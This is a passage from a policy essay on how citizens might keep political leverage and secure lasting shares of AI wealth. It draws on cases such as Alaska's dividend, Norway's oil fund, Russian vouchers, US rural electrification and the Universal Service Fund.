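*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because more of their citizens will be redundant and disaffected, they will be vulnerable to hacking, and AI agents can only simulate the loyalty these states rely on. Disaffection gives people a motive to revolt but not the means. The point about hacking is the strongest, because a rebel who took control of a drone army would need very few followers. That might bring down a government, but it wouldn't necessarily give ordinary people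 more power over the next one.

### What could replace the strike

A strike works because the employer loses more by holding out than by settling. If AI does 90% of a company's work, a strike by all its remaining employees might stop only a tenth of its output. But AI companies could gain something like the power to strike. Carvalho warns that they could pressure a whole country by withdrawing their services.

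Voting is the obvious alternative to striking. *How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. American voters used that power in November 2026 to restrict data centres without having to strike first.

A vote matters only if the loser obeys the result. When Guyana's president lost an election, he left office only after five months of domestic and foreign pressure. The domestic pressure might have mattered much less if he had commanded automated police and relied on income from AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower decline in which elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the law is, until voters can hardly understand or criticise what the government does. As a remedy, Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, so that they don't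 owe their seats to parties or donors.

People may also use their votes for something other than a share of AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research in which workers who lost out to technology moved towards populists even where the state compensated them. They may have done so because a payment doesn't replace the status and sense of purpose that people get from work. Many theories predict instead that such workers will support parties that favour redistribution.

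Consumer demand may give people little political leverage if their income comes from taxes on AI companies, even though household spending makes up around 70% of the US economy. Suppose the owners of AI companies pay $1,000 in tax, the government gives it to the public, and the public spends it all on the companies' products, which cost $600 to make. The owners get their $1,000 back but have used up $600 of energy, materials and machine time. As a group, they would do better to keep the money and use those resources for themselves. A single company still benefits from having customers, because other companies pay most of the tax that funds those customers' spending, so it may favour generous public dividends as long as someone else funds them.

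Control of land and electricity gives people more independent leverage. AI needs data centres, and Carvalho lists restrictions on land and energy among the main limits on AI's growth. He also expects governments to exempt AI companies from these restrictions to keep up with China. Local vetoes over data centres are therefore valuable for now, but a national legislature could remove them.

British coal miners showed that workers can gain political leverage by controlling the power supply, and that they can lose it once governments prepare. Miners made up about 1% of the workforce, yet their industrial action in the winter of 1973–74 led the government to limit most businesses to three days of electricity a week, and the government then lost an election. By the next national strike, in 1984, another government had built up large stocks of coal, and the miners lost after a year on strike. Technicians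 at data centres and power stations might have similar leverage, but AI companies would have good reason to stockpile, build their own generators and automate the technicians' jobs. They could also pay the technicians very well, which wouldn't help anyone else.

Trammell and Ho's "kill switches" on citizen-owned machines would give everyone a substitute for the strike. If citizens held switches on half of a country's data centres and 40% of them switched off their machines in protest, a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity would stop. Protesters would lose their dividends while the machines were off, much as strikers lose their wages, but their leverage wouldn't depend on having skills that AI lacks.

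Trammell and Ho admit that the proposal might sound cartoonish, and that badly designed switches on critical infrastructure would be extremely dangerous. A hacker could trip them, and a protest might shut down a hospital. The manufacturer could also build in an override. Citizens' control would also shrink if AI capital grew and the new machines had no switches. At 25% growth a year, it would fall from half of the total to about 5% in ten years. The law would have to cover new machines as owners built them, which would take continuing political power.

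### Why timing matters

As AI replaces more workers, they have more reason to use their political leverage but less ability to disrupt the economy. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore argues that governments must pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The paper overstates its comparison with oil-rich states by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on that claim.

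Another reason to act early, according to Carvalho, is that nobody yet knows which company will dominate AI. If five companies each had an equal chance of earning $1 trillion by doing so, a proposed 10% levy on the winner would cost each of them $20 billion on average, and each would want the others to pay for lobbying against it. Once one company had won, it would be certain to lose $100 billion and would have $1 trillion with which to fight the levy.

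The forecast could be wrong, and a law written too early might fit the technology badly. Legislators can limit that risk by tying a levy or a public stake to what AI earns. If AI replaces few workers and makes modest profits, such a law will take little. Acting too late is much harder to correct, because by then people may have lost the means to demand anything.

People would also need to notice if their leverage was falling. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country. They think the intelligence curse will have taken hold when the figures look more like those of Norway or Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Like other signs, this one is ambiguous, because a successful campaign to tax AI would also raise the share of revenue that comes from corporate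 taxes.

| Possible sign | What it might mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| AI profits replace wages as the main source of tax | The government depends less on its citizens | Voters have made AI companies pay more |
| Spending on schools and health falls while revenue grows | The government sees less reason to invest in people | There are fewer children, or AI has made services cheaper |
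| Employers operate normally through long strikes | They no longer need the strikers | The union was already weak |
| Machines replace police and soldiers | Fewer people can refuse an order | The government can't find enough recruits |
| Defeated leaders delay leaving office | Votes have lost some of their force | The country had weak institutions before AI |

Several of these signs together would be stronger evidence than any one alone. If a government collected more revenue from AI companies every year while cutting spending on schools and pensions, and voters who objected kept losing even when they were in the majority, the intelligence curse would be the most likely explanation.

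## What institutions must provide for a guarantee to last

A law that people win while they have leverage has to keep working after they lose that leverage. Nobody has tried this with AI, but governments have promised people shares of oil money and state companies, and access to electricity and telephone service. Some of those promises lasted much better than others.

### Alaska's dividend

Altman's model for a public stake in AI companies was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income must go into the fund's principal, which the state may invest but not spend. The fund was worth $89.3 billion in April 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

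The amendment gives the fund's income much less protection. That money goes into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". In 1982 Alaska began paying residents an equal yearly dividend. The formula took 21% of the fund's net income over five years, roughly one average year's income, and divided half of it among everyone eligible. If the fund earned $3 billion a year and 630,000 people qualified, each would get $2,500.

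In 2016, with oil revenue down, Alaska's legislature set aside an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and each Alaskan received $1,022. One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the dividend formula moved the money automatically. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The state constitution generally forbids reserving state revenue for a special purpose, and the 1976 exception covers only money going into the fund. The dividend therefore needs a new appropriation every year, which the governor can veto.

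Alaska's dividend formula is still in state law, but the Juneau Empire notes that legislators don't have to follow it and that they have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. The 2017 dividend was $1,100, when it would otherwise have been more than $2,300, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the smallest ever when adjusted for inflation (KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025)). The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 of energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

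Alaska's politicians keep cutting the dividend, even though nearly every voter receives it, because it competes directly with schools and roads for money. The state has no income tax, and the fund now provides about two-thirds of its general revenue. The 2025 dividends cost about a sixth of what the state drew from the fund that year. The governor had proposed $3,900 each, which would have used up more than half of the state's main reserve. Cutting everyone's dividend equally is also harder on the poor, since losing $1,000 takes 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income. Fortune (2025) reports that some Alaskans spend the money on a holiday, while others rely on it in places where groceries and petrol are very expensive.

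The dividend's future is still in dispute. Walker, running for governor again, proposed ending it with a final $10,000 payment (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). Invested at 5%, that would bring in $500 a year, half of even the 2025 dividend. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won the election, wants to amend the constitution's rules on the fund. Keithley (2026) argues in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment* that merging the fund's protected and spendable accounts would secure the government's revenue, and that families need separate protection for the dividend.

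A constitution could guarantee a percentage instead of a fixed sum. If Alaska had to pay out a quarter of the $4 billion it can draw next year as dividends, each of 630,000 people would get about $1,590. The payment would fall in bad years without violating the guarantee.

### Norway's spending rule

Norway's limits on spending from its oil fund depend more on political agreement than on law. Under a guideline adopted in 2001, governments should over time spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. Governments first estimated that return at 4%, then lowered the estimate to 3% from the 2018 budget (the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*). Planned spending for 2026 is 2.7% of the fund (the Norwegian government's *The Revised National Budget*). For 2027 the government has proposed withdrawing about $64 billion from a fund worth $2.3 trillion (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway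 Plans to Spend $63.6 Billion from Wealth Fund in 2027* (2026)). If the government withdrew 6% a year while the fund earned 3%, and no new oil money came in, the fund would halve in about 23 years.

Norway's finance ministry sets the fund's overall strategy and parliament endorses the main decisions, but the central bank chooses investments and votes the fund's shares without consulting ministers. In a 2026 white paper, the government says the fund is a policy tool only for long-term saving. A single financial goal makes managers easier to judge than the five goals Sanders would give his commission. Public figures show that the central bank earned 15.1% on the fund in 2025, 0.28 percentage points less than its benchmark.

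Politicians still interfere occasionally. In November 2025, parliament asked for a review of the ethical rules on which companies the fund must exclude, and within days the ministry replaced them with temporary ones. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the old rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. Politicians would be similarly tempted to relax the ethical rules of a public fund that depended on AI shares.

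Norway also depends more on its fund each year. Withdrawals will finance about 27% of the central government's budget in 2026, so if the fund lost 40% of its value and withdrawals fell in proportion, the government would have to find about 11% of its budget elsewhere. Blöchliger, an economist at the OECD, describes a debate over whether Norway needs a separate limit on public spending. A fund that held only AI shares could lose 40% much more easily than Norway's, which is spread over thousands of companies.

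### Russia's vouchers

Russia tried giving people the assets themselves. In October 1992 the government began offering vouchers to all 148 million citizens, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*. Each had a face value of about $25. Before July 1994, people could exchange them for shares in their own employer, use them to bid at auctions of other state companies, or put them in an investment fund, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. People could also sell their vouchers.

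At first this spread ownership quickly. The World Bank counted between 12,000 and 14,000 privatised enterprises by July 1994, and The Moscow Times' *The Voucher Is Merely a Beginning* reported that Russia had more shareholders than the United States. But 30% of Russians had sold their vouchers for cash, and only an estimated 46% had invested them (The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization*).

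Within a decade, a few groups of owners dominated the economy. An investment bank's study found that eight of them controlled 85% of the 64 largest privatised companies. In 2000 these groups took in $62 billion, 50% more than the federal budget, according to The Moscow Times' *'Big Eight' Out-Earn the Government*. European Sources Online describes a later report which found that the ten largest groups held about 60% of the stock market.

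Even people who kept their shares often got very little. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, surveyed 148 of the investment funds and argued that they had little influence because managers and other insiders dominated the companies. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid privatisation, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they concluded that it leads to massive self-dealing unless a country already has good ways to control self-dealing.

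Self-dealing can be very profitable. If an oil company could earn $100 million and pays all of it out honestly, a manager who owns 30% of the company gets $30 million. If he instead has the company sell its oil to his own trading firm for $80 million less than it is worth, he gets the $80 million plus 30% of the remaining $20 million, or $86 million. The other shareholders get $14 million instead of $70 million.

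The Russian government made matters worse in 1995 and 1996, after the vouchers had expired, by handing control of some of the most valuable companies to well-connected bankers in return for loans. Limits on selling vouchers would not have prevented that. A scheme that gives people AI shares therefore needs limits on selling them, as well as courts and auditors that protect small shareholders.

Whether a guarantee of compute lasts depends heavily on what people may sell. If Maria sells this month's tokens, she still gets next month's, but a Russian who sold his voucher had nothing left. Altman's universal basic compute would be fairly safe if people could sell only one period's allocation at a time. It would also need a limit on borrowing, since otherwise a lender could advance Maria $500 in return for her next ten years of tokens. Trammell and Ho suggest restricting loans against a basic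 income for similar reasons, and compare this to the US ban on borrowing against Social Security.

### Rural electricity in the United States

Frazier cites rural electricity as a warning about delay, and it also shows how a government can fill a gap left by companies. In the mid-1930s around nine in ten American city homes had electricity, compared with about one in ten farms. Private utilities doubted that lines to scattered farms would be profitable, and often asked farmers to pay for them.

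President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935, and Congress gave it a firmer legal basis in 1936. The agency lent money at low interest, mostly to cooperatives that farmers set up. A household typically paid $5 to join and had one vote for the board. Standard designs brought the cost of a mile of line below $1,000. Repaying $1,000 over 25 years costs $57 a year at 3% interest and $94 at 8%, so with three farms to a mile, the lower rate saved each farm about $12 a year. By the early 1950s roughly nine in ten farms had electricity, and the cooperatives had repaid nearly all their loans on time.

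The cooperatives also gave farmers a way to defend the programme. In December 1972 President Nixon's administration ended the 2% loans that the cooperatives relied on. Their national association lobbied against the decision, and by May 1973 Congress had restored lending, although most borrowers had to pay 5%. Even if the cooperatives had lost, they would have kept the lines they had built.

An AI cooperative could borrow from the government to buy chips and run open-weight models for its members. Maria and other small business owners in Laredo would then control their supplier. However, a power line can last 35 years, while AI chips may be out of date in five. Over 35 years, the cooperative would have to borrow seven times, and it would depend on the government each time. Members might also lose interest. In many electricity cooperatives today, fewer than one in ten members vote for the board.

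### The Universal Service Fund

The Universal Service Fund, which Frazier suggests as one source of money for his token floor, shows how a levy's base can erode even when nobody repeals the levy. Under a 1996 law, telecommunications companies pay a percentage of certain revenue to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural clinics. The levy covers interstate and international telephone service but mostly leaves out broadband. As people moved their calls and messages to the internet, the taxable revenue shrank, and the rate rose from under 6% in 2000 to more than 36% in 2025. Companies generally pass the charge on to customers, so people who still rely on telephones pay the most relative to what they spend.

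Raising $8 billion takes a 10% levy if the companies have $80 billion of taxable revenue, but a 32% levy if they have $25 billion. The revenue subject to Frazier's charge on AI companies could shrink in the same way. If the charge applied only to the sale of tokens, a company could avoid it by giving the tokens away and billing for finished work, or by taking a commission on everything an agent buys.

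Congress could let an agency update the definition, but opponents might then argue that Congress had given away its power to tax. Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, made that argument against the Universal Service Fund and won in a federal appeals court in 2024. The Supreme Court reversed the decision 6–3 in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the law set adequate limits, partly because the agency could collect only what was "sufficient" to support the services Congress had described. A law creating an AI Access Fund would need similar limits on what the money was for.

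Even so, the levy has outlasted a more popular programme. In 2021 Congress set aside about $14 billion for the Affordable Connectivity Program, which took up to $30 a month off internet bills for most of the roughly 23 million households that enrolled. When the money ran out in mid-2024, Congress let the programme end. The electricity cooperatives had won back their loans with far fewer members, probably in part because they already had offices, elected boards and lobbyists.

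### Seven conditions

The cases suggest that a guarantee is more likely to last if it has the following:

- *A revenue base that can't easily leave.* An AI company can move, but its customers mostly won't, so a government can tax what it sells to them, or own shares in it.
- *Secure legal title.* Alaska protected the fund but not the payment. People need a claim to the payment itself that they can enforce in court.
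- *Limits on sale.* People can safely sell one month's allocation, but not all their future ones.
- *Independent management.* Managers need a clear goal and protection from ministers, and the public needs regular accounts to check their work.
- *Choice of provider.* Farmers usually had only one electricity supplier but could vote out its board. People who can neither leave a supplier nor control it have little protection against bad service.
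- *Privacy from both the state and the supplier.* A dividend reveals almost nothing about the person who receives it, whereas an AI service may learn about her illnesses, debts and politics. None of the five cases tests this condition.
- *A broad constituency that defends the benefit.* The beneficiaries need to be organised as well as numerous. Support from more than one party also helps, as the fate of the Swedish wage-earner funds shows.

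Five cases can't show that every condition is essential. Norway's oil fund has lasted because successive governments have agreed on its rules, even though no individual Norwegian has a legal claim to any part of it. A country with less political agreement would need to put more of its guarantee into law.

The table shows how far the main proposals meet these conditions. A dash means that the condition hardly applies.

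| Proposal | Revenue that stays | Legal title | Limits on sale | Independent managers | Choice of provider | Privacy | Constituency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to AI" (Lehane) | No, for free tiers | No | – | No | Yes | Promised | Many users, not organised |
| Universal basic compute (Altman) | Unspecified | No | No | No | No | Unspecified | Everyone |
| Frazier's token floor | Mostly | Yes, by statute | Unspecified | Unspecified | Yes | Unspecified | Every American |
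| Personal AI (Drago and Laine) | – | Yes, for hardware people own | No | – | Yes | Yes | People who can pay |
| Sanders's fund | Mostly | No personal claim | Yes | Partly | – | – | Every American |
| Altman's 5% stakes | Depends on companies agreeing | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | – | – | Every American, for very little money |
| Universal basic capital | Yes, through shares | Yes | Only if the law adds them | – | – | – | Every owner |

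Sanders's bill has the same gap as Alaska's constitution, because it would lock up the shares but let Congress decide each year whether to pay anyone. Congress could fix this by giving each resident a right to a set percentage of what the fund pays out. Frazier's plan has a more basic problem, because a later Congress could repeal it. Its best protection would be the number of people and small businesses that came to rely on the tokens, if they organised.

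Drago and Laine's plan does best on privacy and choice because people would own their hardware and wouldn't need annual funding. But those who couldn't afford the hardware would get nothing. A cooperative could include them, though they would then depend on cheap public loans.

### Countries without AI companies

Most of these designs assume that a government can take shares in the leading AI companies or make them pay for the scheme. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, so most governments can't take shares in them and have limited power to make them pay. They also can't order a foreign company to serve their citizens. South Korea could attach conditions to its free service because Korean companies were willing to run it.

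Governments can still tax AI sold to their own residents, but this may not raise much. A 3% tax on $1 billion of sales brings in $30 million, or $1.50 per person in a country of 20 million. The United States may also retaliate. Canada dropped its tax on the revenue of large digital companies in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

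A government that buys shares in AI companies can benefit from their profits without having to tax them. Norway hosts no frontier developer, but slightly more than half of its fund's benchmark is in the United States, so Norwegians already profit when American AI companies do well. Poor countries can't easily copy this. A fund that spends 3% of its value each year would need $4,000 per person to pay for $120 of AI per person annually. In a country with an average annual income of $1,000, that is four years' income.

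Other proposals would have companies pay the rest of the world directly. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they became enormous relative to the world economy. As with an early levy, companies might accept such a clause now but refuse it once those profits looked likely.

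Even a large windfall would be modest if everyone shared it. World output is around $120 trillion a year. Suppose a clause took 1% of a company's annual profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of those between 1% and 10%. A company with $2.4 trillion in profit, far more than any company has ever made, would owe about $251 billion, or $31 per person worldwide. If only the poorest billion people received it, each would get $251, which would matter a great deal to them.

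No leading developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest, and promised anything above the caps to its non-profit parent. It removed the caps when it restructured in October 2025 and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares. The shares may prove more valuable than the promised profits, since investors might never have reached the caps. Still, OpenAI was able to renegotiate the promise before it had to pay anything, so a lasting clause needs beneficiaries or a court with the power to refuse changes.

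International funds are at an early stage. The Future of Life Institute's *AI's Role in Reshaping Power Distribution* describes the Windfall Trust, a project begun in 2024 that aims to build a safety net for everyone in the world. It has no power to tax, so it would need companies or governments to contribute. Also in 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI, mainly to help poorer countries get computing, data and training. The UN has since discussed raising up to $3 billion in voluntary contributions, about $1.50 for each of the two billion people without internet access.

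For now, open-weight models are the most dependable option for these countries, because developers can't take back downloaded copies. Several small countries could share a data centre to run them. The countries would still need to import chips, and the United States restricts who may buy the best ones.

### Withdrawing access from opponents

A government that provides AI to everyone can also withdraw it from people it dislikes. Officials in Leflore County, Mississippi, did this with food in the winter of 1962–63. After Black residents tried to register to vote, the county stopped distributing federal surplus food that more than 20,000 people, most of them Black, relied on. Civil rights groups brought in food by lorry, and distribution resumed only after pressure from Washington.

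Digital records make it easier to single people out. In Venezuela, many people need a government identity card to get subsidised food. During the 2018 presidential election, the ruling party set up stalls near polling stations where voters could have their cards scanned in the hope of a bonus. People could fear losing their food even if officials didn't know how they had voted.

A government could withdraw an AI allowance less visibly. It might slow down a critic's service or switch her to a weaker model, and she might never find out. It could also read what she asked.

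How much power this gives a government depends on how easily people can replace what they lose. If Maria can buy the same AI for $10 a month, the threat of losing a $10 allowance won't silence her. If a public dividend provides most of her income, or an agent holds all her business records, the threat is much more serious. The objection therefore applies more strongly to generous income schemes than to a small token floor, although supporters of small government tend to raise it against both. A government can also cut off access that people buy for themselves, as many have done by shutting down the internet during protests.

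Simple rules make abuse harder. If every resident qualifies, officials can't choose who gets access. The law can also require a hearing before anyone loses access. The US Supreme Court established such a rule for welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, reasoning that a person who loses her only income can't wait for a later appeal. For AI, the rule would have to cover drops in quality as well as complete bans. To detect those drops, independent testers would have to compare the service different people receive.

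Cryptography can keep the state from learning how people use their tokens. One way is a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. Maria's phone would create a random serial number and disguise it mathematically. The Treasury would check that she was eligible and sign the disguised number without seeing the original. Her phone would then remove the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original number. An AI provider could confirm that the signature was real and that nobody had used the number before, but neither it nor the Treasury could tell from the token that it was Maria's.

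Her questions might still identify her, so she would also need protection from the provider, such as the confidential computing that Drago and Laine suggest. Anonymous tokens would also be easy to sell, since nobody would know whose they were. A government could reduce this problem by making tokens expire each month, so that nobody could sell years of them at once. A provider would also find it harder to ban someone who had tried to make a weapon. This second problem is harder to solve, and might justify allowing anonymous access to ordinary models but requiring identity checks for the most dangerous capabilities.

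All these safeguards depend on a government that obeys its own courts. If it doesn't, people's best protection is AI that the government can't switch off remotely, such as an open-weight model on a computer at home. That model would be weaker than the government's models, but it could still help a tenant understand an eviction notice or write a leaflet.
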